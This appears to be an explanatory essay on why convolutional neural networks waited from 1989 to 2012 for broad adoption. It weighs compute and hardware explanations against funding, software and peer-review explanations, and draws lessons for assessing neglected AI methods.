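# What the delayed payoff of convolutional networks implies for spotting neglected AI methods

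## Convolutional networks and the wait from 1989 to 2012

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by applying the same small learned filters at every position in the image. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten postal codes in 1989, and by 1996 American banks were using a successor to read cheques. But most computer vision researchers preferred other methods until 2012, when a convolutional network won the field's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within about two years, the field had switched to convolutional networks.

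People who fund research, choose what to work on or forecast AI progress often encounter methods that work on some task but have few users, as convolutional networks did in 1995. Whether the 23-year wait offers them any guidance depends on what caused it. Understanding the cause requires some knowledge of how convolutional networks work and when the relevant events happened.

### Filters, shared weights and backpropagation

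A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. In an image classifier, the first layer takes pixel brightnesses as inputs, and the last layer has one output per class.

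What makes a network convolutional is the way its early layers use their weights. Take an image three pixels high and four wide, in which 1 is ink and 0 is blank paper, and a filter of two by two weights:

```
image         filter        feature map
0 0 1 1       -1 +1         0 2 0
0 0 1 1       -1 +1         0 2 0
0 0 1 1
```

The network first places the filter over the four pixels at the top left, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds the results. All four pixels are 0, so the sum is 0. One pixel to the right, the filter covers a blank column and an inked one, so the sum is (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2. After one more step, it covers only ink, and the weights cancel to give 0. The second row gives the same three sums. The grid of six sums is called a feature map, and its 2s mark the left edge of the pen stroke. If that edge were one pixel further left, the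 2s would be too.

This filter has four weights. If each of the six units in the feature map had its own weight for each of the twelve pixels, the layer would need 72 weights. The saving grows quickly with size. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, presented by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues in 1989, describes a network in which one feature map had 576 units. Each unit was connected to a five-by-five patch of pixels, and all 576 used the same 25 weights and one bias. Without sharing, those units would have needed 14,976 parameters instead of 26. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters.

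A network with fewer parameters can learn from fewer examples. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) give a rule of thumb that the gap between the error rates on new images and on the training images is roughly k(h/P)^α. Here P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the model (loosely, how many different patterns it could fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the capacity therefore narrows the gap as much as doubling the number of labelled images. Reducing capacity helps only if the smaller model can still do the task. Weight sharing assumes that a detector that is useful in one part of an image will be useful in the others, which is a good assumption for pictures.

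After each filtering layer, these early networks averaged small blocks of the feature map, usually two by two, halving its resolution. Approximate positions were enough for the later layers, because a horizontal stroke at the top and a slanting one below it make a seven even if the strokes are slightly out of place. Those layers filtered the smaller maps, combining edges into corners and corners into shapes.

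Backpropagation sets the filter weights automatically, by working out how much each weight contributed to an error and changing it accordingly. A chain of two weights shows the arithmetic, leaving out the fixed curve. Suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, which gives a middle value of 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1.

The algorithm then works backwards from the output. A small rise in the output raises the squared error at a rate of 2×(3−2) = 2. The second weight multiplies a middle value of 1, so the error changes with that weight at a rate of 2×1 = 2, which is called the weight's gradient. The middle value affects the error through the second weight, at a rate of 2×3 = 6. The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is 6×2 = 12. The algorithm subtracts a hundredth of each gradient from its weight,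 which changes the first weight to 0.38 and the second to 2.98. The output drops to about 2.26 and the squared error to about 0.07. Training repeats this step over thousands or millions of labelled examples. In a convolutional layer, the algorithm adds up the gradients from every position the filter visited and then changes the shared weight once.

### The rival: support vector machines

In most pattern recognition in the 1990s, as LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, an engineer designed a fixed procedure for extracting features from an image, and a general-purpose classifier learned to sort the results. The support vector machine became the favourite classifier. The features, which might be counts of edges in various directions in each region of the picture, turn every image into a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Training looks for the flat boundary that separates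 two classes of points with the widest possible empty margin on either side. Only the points closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. If no flat boundary separates the classes, a function called a kernel compares the images as though they lay in a space of many more dimensions, where one may exist. The method appeals to theorists because its training problem has a single best solution that an algorithm can reliably find, which backpropagation through several layers cannot guarantee. However, the machine learns only one layer of weights on top of features fixed in advance, so training cannot recover anything those features miss.

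### From the neocognitron to the cheque reader

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network with the basic layout of a convolutional network. Its design was modelled on findings about the visual cortex of cats, and it alternated layers that detect local features with layers that blur their positions. Fukushima had no way to train all the layers together towards correct labels. Several people had already worked out versions of backpropagation, the method later used for this, but it became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

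Yann LeCun put the two together. He began experimenting with convolutional networks as a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto and joined Bell Labs in October 1988. The group there had a collection of digits from envelopes processed by the post office in Buffalo, New York. In an interview with Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, LeCun recalled beating all earlier results on that collection within two months. LeCun, Boser and colleagues published the work in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), which describes a single network that learns the whole task of classifying digits from size-normalised images. The network had about 9,760 parameters, trained for three days on a Sun workstation with 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and misread about 5% of the 2,007 test digits.

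The 2,578-parameter network, derived from the first by pruning, followed within months. To get its error rate on handwritten digits down to 1%, it had to reject 9% of the digits as too uncertain to classify. The researchers then loaded the trained network onto a commercial signal-processing chip in a personal computer, where it read more than ten digits a second from a video camera. So the hardware of 1989 could both train and run the method, at least for digits.

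Development groups at Bell Labs began building products to read fax forms, postal codes and cheques. Banks considered an automatic cheque reader worth buying if it could read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and leave the rest for a clerk. The system that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 read 82% of a test set of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and left 17% for a clerk. Its predecessor read 68% correctly at the same error rate. The new system was built around LeNet-5, a convolutional network with seven layers, 345,308 connections and about 60,000 parameters, which was first trained on 500,000 images of characters. NCR, a maker of banking machines, built the system into its products, and American banks had used it since June 1996 to read millions of cheques a day. At one point LeCun's system was reading more than 10% of all cheques deposited in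 the United States, according to a figure from the journalist Cade Metz in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

### Out of fashion, then ImageNet

By the time the 1998 paper appeared, interest had moved elsewhere. Colleagues in LeCun's own group at Bell Labs, including Vladimir Vapnik and Corinna Cortes, had written the first papers on support vector machines. The cheque-reading project had broken up in 1996, when AT&T split into separate companies. Attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complicated images had gone badly, and some researchers had left for other topics. According to Understanding AI, a computer science student at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 could come away from the lecture on neural networks thinking they were a backwater.

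In the same building, a team under Fei-Fei Li was assembling ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it. ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, compared with about 9,000 images in 101 categories in Li's previous collection, Caltech 101. Li and the graduate student Jia Deng had first calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to pick and label the images. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years, with three people checking every picture. The team released ImageNet in 2009 to little attention, and from 2010 ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.

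The contest's usual measure is the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the five that a program ranks as most probable. Entries built on support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it.

In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. It won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, that the winning result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger portion of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error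 rate of 18.2%, eight points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers but used hand-designed features.

AlexNet was recognisably the same kind of network as LeNet-5, with eight layers of weights instead of seven and some newer training techniques. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5 and some 6,000 times as many as the first zip-code network, and it was trained on about 160 times as many images as that first network. The Toronto group trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards of a kind sold to video-game players, only about twice as long as the Bell Labs group's training had taken in 1989. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the field switched to such networks over "the next year or two".

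### What counts as delayed, and as neglected

The delay in a method's payoff starts with the first published result in which the method does a real task about as well as the best alternatives of its day. It ends with the first result in which the method clearly beats established methods on a problem the wider field considers central, provided that most of the field then adopts it. For convolutional networks, the delay lasted 23 years, from 1989 to 2012.

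The length of the delay depends on which payoff is counted. Convolutional networks succeeded commercially at reading cheques by the mid-1990s, after six or seven years, which is an unremarkable delay for a laboratory invention. But that success did not change the rest of computer vision. The much larger payoff, in recognising ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, took 23 years.

A neglected method is one that works on some task but receives a small share of its field's papers, money, software and compute (the amount of calculation available for training a model). Neglect is therefore relative to a field and a period. Convolutional networks were neglected in general object recognition from the late 1990s to 2012, but not in cheque reading. Research on them also continued to be published, and the AlexNet paper cites work on them from 2003, 2004, 2009, 2010 and 2011. The ImageNet contest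 gives a crude measure of the neglect, since its entries don't show what people were trying in private. None of the eleven teams that took part in 2010 entered a deep neural network, and Hinton's group was the first to do so, in 2012. Calling a method neglected doesn't imply blame, because a field may have good reason to pass over a method that cannot yet do what the field needs.

### Two explanations of the wait

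The compute explanation is that convolutional networks succeeded once hardware was powerful enough and labelled datasets were large enough, and could not have succeeded much earlier. This fits the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that use growing compute eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

The institutional explanation is that the timing of the 2012 result depended on funding, software, peer review, benchmarks and researchers' attention. On this view, the result could have come years sooner if more people had worked on convolutional networks with better support.

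## The case that the method was waiting for compute

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known version of the compute explanation. In this essay on seventy years of AI research, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but most researchers work as though the amount available to them were fixed, because a typical project ends before the growth makes much difference. With fixed compute, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use the extra compute that has become available. The breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up a general method. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to him to scale without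 limit.

Most of Sutton's examples come from other parts of AI. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s. He gives computer vision one short paragraph, which says that early researchers looked for edges, for generalised cylinders (simple solids that approximate the parts of an object) or for SIFT features, a hand-designed description of small patches of an image. The field has discarded all this, and modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

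### The premises against the dates

Training AlexNet needed a million times as much calculation as training the zip-code network of 1989, but took only about twice as long. The million-fold figure is a crude estimate, made by multiplying the growth in parameters by the growth in training images.

Planning as though compute were fixed was more reasonable than Sutton allows. He writes that massive growth arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but the larger payoff from convolutional networks took 23 years. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it rises less than threefold during a three-year doctorate. A student in 1998 who knew this trend, and knew that object recognition needed a much larger increase, would still have been sensible to write a thesis on support vector machines. The same goes for a funder who needs results within one grant.

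The contest results fit the claim that built-in knowledge helps at first but later stops bringing gains. The best ImageNet entry with hand-designed features improved by only two percentage points between 2010 and 2012, when AlexNet beat it by eleven. But two years is a short time to identify a plateau, and nobody could have been sure of one before AlexNet's result.

### Hinton's estimate of the shortage

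Sutton doesn't say how much compute vision lacked, but Hinton gave a figure in a 2012 lecture on the history of backpropagation. By the late 1990s, he said, most serious machine-learning researchers had abandoned the algorithm. Support vector machines took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. The popular explanation for abandoning backpropagation was that it couldn't make good use of several layers of learned features. Hinton thought this explanation was largely wrong. He said computers had been thousands of times too slow, and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, for the tasks on which backpropagation would eventually win, such as vision and speech.

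Hinton also blamed the practice of starting deep networks with weights that were too small. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a weight at each layer as it moves back through the network. With weights of 0.1, five layers shrink the gradient to a hundred-thousandth of its size, and the earliest layers hardly learn. But Hinton called convolutional networks the exception to the trouble with many layers, and the cheque reader supports this. Bad starting weights therefore explain the general decline of neural networks better than they explain the delay for convolutional networks, and the remaining explanations for that delay are compute and data.

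His figure for data is about right. The ImageNet contest offered some 130 times as many images as the earlier collection Caltech 101. But labelled photographs don't get cheaper just because chips do. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, credit the internet with a dramatic fall in the cost of collecting and labelling data. Even a perfect forecast of the price of computation, made in 1998, would not have shown when ImageNet would appear. So Sutton's argument about the falling cost of computation doesn't cover the data half of Hinton's explanation.

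Hinton had reason to favor this explanation, since he had worked on neural networks throughout and it attributes the delay to the hardware. But he also described a 1995 bet that shows how little weight experts gave to hardware at the time. Larry Jackel, a research group head at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both were wrong, and neither bet was about how fast computers would become.

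### Convolution is itself human knowledge

Sutton advises near the end of his essay against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". A convolution builds in assumptions about both space and symmetry, because its designers decide in advance that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Sutton still held this view in a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, where he treated three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as features of one particular world, which a program should discover by itself (reported in Chinese by 胡, 2026, in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

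The contradiction shrinks if built-in knowledge is a matter of degree. In the support vector approach, people designed every feature. In a convolutional network, people design the pattern of connections, but the network learns its filters in training. Convolutional networks contained much less human knowledge than their main rival, though more than a network in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Read this way, the episode supports the claim that methods with less built-in knowledge outperform those with more.

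If built-in knowledge eventually limits performance, convolution should itself become a handicap once compute and data are plentiful enough. Researchers have been able to test this since 2020, when they began training competitive image classifiers without convolution.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a type of network that had become standard for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. At that size, a picture 224 pixels square gives 196 patches. In each layer, self-attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, and training determines how much it draws from each. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn this from the images.

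How well this worked depended on the number of training images. With the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet contest, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparably sized ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. With 14 million to 300 million images, they caught up and moved ahead. The largest one trained on 303 million images that Google had collected, and its first choice of label was correct for 88.55% of ImageNet test pictures. A large ResNet trained on the same collection reached 87.54% with about four times as much compute. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the two designs under more closely matched conditions, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute for equal performance. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions that designers build in.

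The ResNet was an old design by then, and newer convolutional networks did better, though the earlier result had seemed to fit what Sutton's argument predicts for convolution. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) compares one with similarly sized Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small windows of the image. After training on a large dataset, the convolutional network was at least as accurate and slightly faster.

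Smith, Brock and colleagues made the largest-scale comparison in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained NFNets, an existing family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing the design. They then trained each network briefly on ImageNet and compared its accuracy with published results for vision transformers. They measured compute in hours on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google chip for neural networks.

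| Network | Main operation | Core hours of initial training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolution | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | attention | about 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | attention | about 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | attention | about 280,000 | 90.45% |

Changing the brief final training raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The comparison is inexact because the transformers had learned from a 3-billion-image version of the collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' compute from speed tests. The NFNets were also tuned for this chip and do less well on others. Even so, two very different designs ended within a few tenths of a point of each other. Hybrids of the two do at least as well. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes one that reached 90.88% with about two-thirds of the computation that ViT-G/14 used.

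Smith and colleagues think their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result supports compute as the explanation for the wait. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so larger-scale training made far more difference than swapping convolution for attention. The result also counts against the claim that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress, because convolution was not limiting the network at 110,000 core hours.

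The same experiments suggest why convolution was so valuable in 2012. AlexNet's training set was about the size at which vision transformers fell behind convolutional networks, so a network with less built-in knowledge would probably have done worse that year. If so, the more general method would have taken longer to succeed, and a funder who chose purely on generality would have backed it too early.

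### Brooks's reply

About a week after Sutton published his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded with *A Better Lesson*. His first objection was that people had designed the front end of convolutional networks to recognise objects anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this as well, he wrote, would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude".

This forecast turned out to be wrong about compute. Vision transformers learn most of what convolution builds in, yet Dosovitskiy and colleagues needed less compute for them than for ResNets of equal accuracy. But the transformers needed at least ten times as many images before they pulled ahead. Their design also retains a little human knowledge of images, because cutting a picture into square patches groups neighbouring pixels.

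Brooks also complained more broadly that learning moves human work around without removing it. Someone still has to choose the network's design, work out how to train it and assemble the examples. His example was a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network for autonomous driving misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person makes that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a way of judging colours under changing light. Brooks argued that if they instead collect and label enough pictures to teach it, they put in just as much knowledge. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

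ImageNet bears out his description, since it depended on people checking every picture. But a hand-designed feature doesn't improve when computers get faster, whereas a good network design and a labelled dataset allow further gains. In 2023, Smith and colleagues got much better results from the 2021 NFNet design by training larger versions on more images. The human contribution can also be small. Leech and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who already knows the best practices of 2011 needs only 1,032 more bits of instructions, or about 130 typed characters, to train an ImageNet classifier with 95% accuracy. However, those practices already included convolution and backpropagation.

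A reader who commented under Brooks's post took a middle position, arguing that researchers should build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution passes this test for photographs, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the frame. A fixed set of features often fails it by discarding details that a classifier needs. The reader admitted that it is not obvious how to find such knowledge, but an assessor can apply the test to a method before it has succeeded.

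Brooks also doubted that the growth in compute would last. He wrote that some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Yet the compute used for leading AI systems rose by ten orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2020, according to Leech and colleagues. Cheaper transistors explain only part of that increase, because companies also spent much more and bought chips better suited to the work. Sutton's conclusion can therefore hold even if chip progress slows, but only if people decide to pay for more compute, and no law makes such spending grow exponentially.

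### The right kind of hardware

How much useful calculation a machine can do for a neural network depends on the machine's design as well as its number of transistors. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes much of the delay to hardware design. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

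A computer's main processor, the CPU, is good at complicated instructions but works through them largely in sequence, and its data arrives from memory through a single channel. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, which programmers organise as multiplications of matrices, or grids of numbers. Many of these steps are independent. For instance, when a two-by-two filter produces a feature map of six sums, no sum depends on any other, so six small processors could compute them at the same time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has many simple processors because video games need the same arithmetic for many points of a picture at once.

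Hooker shows how much difference GPUs made by comparing two projects. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The growth in computing from 1989 to 2012 also seems to have exceeded ordinary progress in chips. If AlexNet took a million times as much calculation as the zip-code network in twice the time, its hardware was about 500,000 times as fast at this kind of work. Doubling every two years for 23 years would have made hardware about 2,900 times as fast, and doubling every 18 months about 41,000 times. The estimate is rough, but the gap is wide, and the Toronto group's two GPUs help explain it.

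Engineers had tried to build suitable machines much earlier. According to Hooker, most of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s and early 1990s favoured the logic-based programming then popular in AI. Some promising neural-network chips followed, but custom chips cost too much to revise, and there was no consumer market to pay for them as video game players later paid for the GPU. Even in 2020, she notes, a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop.

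Hooker goes too far in claiming that on CPUs "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers". The Bell Labs group had done it on a workstation in three days. CPUs did keep such networks small, which was a serious obstacle to recognising objects in photographs, though not to reading digits. Leech and colleagues call the hardware explanation obviously incomplete. They say that better training techniques also mattered, as did mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a large network was bound to overfit, meaning that it would fit its training examples too closely to work well on new ones.

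Her refinement makes the payoff harder to predict. In 1995, anyone could extrapolate the price of transistors, but few people would have expected hardware built for video games to advance computer vision. Her refinement also weakens the claim that nothing could have been done sooner, because a sponsor willing to pay for custom chips might have shortened the wait. How much sooner researchers could have used GPUs depends on when the first experiments with them took place.

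Hardware may still be influencing which methods succeed. Hooker's example is the capsule network, designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks such as their trouble with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and similar chips. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, worries that chips built specially for AI may narrow the range of workable algorithms too early. But a poor fit with current chips doesn't show that a method would succeed on better ones, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. An assessor still has reason to check the fit, because a disappointing result is weaker evidence against a method if the chips suited it poorly.

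### What the argument could have forecast

A funder who accepted Sutton's argument in 1998 would have preferred learned features to hand-designed ones. That was good advice, but it left several candidates. A fully connected network is more general than a convolutional one, so his warning against building in ideas about space would have favoured it. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, were also general learners. Even the support vector machine is a general-purpose classifier, and only the features that engineers fed it were specific to images.

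The date was no easier to predict. Suppose someone in 1995 had guessed that computers were a thousand times too slow, a gap that takes ten doublings to close. In an interview published in Chinese, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton said computing power doubles every 18 months, which would give 2010. A doubling every two years would give 2015. If computers were 8,000 times too slow, which also fits Hinton's "thousands", the dates become 2014 and 2021. The range includes the true date, but it is 11 years wide, and Hinton gave the size of the gap only in 2012. To estimate the gap earlier, a forecaster would have needed to know how fast error falls as training grows, which small experiments can sometimes indicate.

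Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The hard reading supports bold forecasts but fits convolutional networks badly, because they needed a useful assumption about images as well as scale. The soft reading fits them well, but it summarizes how past methods fared and gives little help in choosing between two methods that both learn from data.

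Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, show how hard the bitter lesson is to apply before the outcome is known. In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that it was "an interesting question" whether they are an instance of it. They use massive computation, but they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the lesson. If language models keep their lead instead, other people will be able to cite them as support for the lesson too, because they use so much compute.

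Sutton has since acted on his view. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that he had co-founded a company called Oak Lab and had described current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient". He thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also objects to synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a model or simulator, partly because somebody must choose what to generate, which lets human judgement back in, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix … is ‘a big mistake’*. The objection is weaker for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

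Oak Lab aims to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. That is roughly the power a human brain uses, a figure Brooks cited against Sutton in 2019. Sutton also told 金 that in eight years the field would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts language models. These forecasts specify a method and a date, which Sutton's 2019 essay did not. But they are based on his view of what intelligence requires, and the falling price of compute doesn't settle whether that view is right. Patel also expects most future compute to go into learning from experience, but he sees no reason why that learning shouldn't start from a language model.

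## The case that institutions set the date

Cheap computation doesn't help a method until someone decides to use it for that method, and in the 2000s few people in computer vision would have used it for convolutional networks. Supporters of the institutional explanation blame a lack of money and software, hostile peer review, and the benchmarks (the shared datasets and scores researchers used to compare methods).

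Much of the evidence comes from LeCun, who took part in most of the episodes and thinks the field treated neural networks badly. Other scholars have since studied the period through interviews, paper counts and citation data, which provide a partial check on his account.

### Funding

An unpopular method needs a sponsor who will wait for results, and grant panels are often unwilling to wait. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, cite several studies in which panels gave novel proposals lower scores, and attribute this less to individual bias than to the difficulty of judging work that has no established community of qualified reviewers.

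Companies can be just as impatient. The break-up of AT&T separated LeCun's research group from the engineers who had turned its work into products. LeCun became a department head and, he told Mitchell, decided to drop neural networks. He spent about five years working on compressing scanned documents for the internet before returning to neural networks in 2002. The two patents on convolutional networks had gone to NCR, where he says nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He opened champagne when they expired in 2007. The patents probably mattered less than the lost years, because he had resumed his research well before they expired, and a Microsoft group under his former colleague Patrice Simard published on convolutional networks in 2003.

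The best-known exception to this impatience was a small programme on neural computation and perception, led by Hinton, that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding in 2004. LeCun joined, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had worked with him on the cheque reader. According to LeCun, they set out to revive interest in neural networks, and it took them about ten years. They began calling the subject "deep learning" because people laughed at the old name. When NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, rejected their proposal for an official workshop in 2007, CIFAR paid for an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came. LeCun dates the rebirth of the field from that meeting.

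It is harder to say that CIFAR brought the 2012 result forward, because the group spent much of its time on learning from unlabelled data, and AlexNet learned only from labelled images. LeCun recalls that he, Hinton and Bengio were obsessed with this kind of learning. They thought each layer of a deep network had to be trained on unlabelled data before backpropagation could be useful. This turned out to be unnecessary. A simpler fixed function in each unit, proper scaling of the numbers passing through the network and a few other tricks were enough.

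Groups outside the CIFAR programme were making progress too. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked in Switzerland, points out in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that in 2010 a network trained by backpropagation on distorted images set a new record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He took this as a sign that good use of modern hardware mattered more than new algorithms. CIFAR kept together the people who eventually succeeded, but without it another group might have succeeded soon afterwards.

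A much larger sponsor might have made more difference. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the compute used for well-known AI systems. That compute doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with progress in chips. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, largely because people spent more, which they could have done earlier. But a sponsor who paid for a hundred times the usual compute in 2003 would also have had to pay for a million labelled photographs.

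### Software

A researcher who wanted to try a convolutional network in 1987 had to start by writing the software. Each type of layer needed code to compute its outputs and to pass gradients back through it. The program also needed a way to describe a network, so that the researcher could try a different arrangement of layers without rewriting everything. Mistakes were hard to find, because a network with slightly wrong gradients often still learns, only less well.

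LeCun began such a program, called SN, during the last six months of his doctorate. He wrote it with Léon Bottou, an undergraduate who needed a project and wanted to work on neural networks. They wrote their own interpreter for the programming language Lisp so that users could give the simulator instructions. LeCun moved to Toronto in mid-1987, where he finished the program and added weight sharing. Hinton thought LeCun was getting nothing done because he spent all his time programming. By early 1988 LeCun was testing convolutional networks on characters he had drawn with a mouse.

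The tool took about a year to build, but once LeCun arrived at Bell Labs with working code, the record on postal digits took two months. Few people would have spent a year building a tool for a method they doubted. Support vector machines were easier to share because the same program works for any set of features.

Still, a year of programming can't account for a 23-year delay. The Bell Labs group had SN from 1988, and any other well-staffed laboratory could have written something similar. Convenient libraries did not come before the breakthrough. Dotan and Milli describe PyTorch and TensorFlow, which compute gradients automatically, as tools that Facebook and Google developed as deep learning became popular. The Toronto group wrote its own GPU code for AlexNet. The lack of software didn't stop anyone who was determined, but it probably reduced the number of people who tried convolutional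 networks, which matters if success depended on many people trying.

### Peer review

Reviewers can keep a method unpopular without ill will. If few of them know it, they can't easily tell good papers about it from bad ones, so they reject more of both. Students notice and choose other topics, which leaves even fewer reviewers who know the method.

Something like this seems to have happened at NIPS. Simard and two colleagues remarked in their 2003 paper that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected there, which had become a running joke among researchers. The correlation doesn't prove bias, because the papers may have been worse, particularly if the best researchers had already moved to other subjects. But LeCun says that conferences rejected most neural network papers because nobody wanted to hear about them. He noticed a change in 2007 or 2008, when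 the community had grown enough for such papers to reach reviewers who knew the subject.

The change came later at computer vision's own conferences. In 2011 LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper to CVPR, one of the most important of these, on labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. By his account, their convolutional network equalled or beat the best published results and ran fifty times faster than its closest competitor. All three reviews were extremely negative. One objection was that learning features was pointless when people could build them in by hand. LeCun thought the reviewers mostly didn't believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well.

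Yann LeCun wrote to Serge Belongie, a programme chair of the computer vision conference CVPR, that machine learning researchers had no reason to submit papers there when nobody could understand them, and that he would tell his students not to bother. In June 2012 ICML, a machine learning conference, published his group's work as *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*. Later that year Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to a packed room at a vision workshop in Florence. He didn't explain what a convolutional network was, and LeCun thinks only a handful of people there knew.

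The vision researchers in Florence had had opportunities to find out. In slides on methods that learn their own features, LeCun (2013) lists convolutional networks for detecting faces and people from 1993 onwards, and for labelling scenes in 2008. For object recognition, he lists hand-designed features with support vector machines in 2005 and 2006, then convolutional networks from 2009. LeCun was an advocate of these networks, and his list gives years without error rates. But it suggests that the researchers had missed nearly twenty years of work on problems close to their own.

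The sceptics' doubts were reasonable, because success on handwritten digits is weak evidence about photographs. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher and sceptic, told Hinton that he would need results on the real-world datasets the field used. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped to inspire AlexNet. When AlexNet met his demand, the doubters moved quickly. In Florence they asked whether the result would extend to finding objects within a picture, and whether other groups could reproduce it. Many went home to check, and they had their answers within a year or two. Ross Girshick and colleagues, including Malik, adapted AlexNet to detect objects in PASCAL VOC, an established collection of photographs, and got better results than any earlier method.

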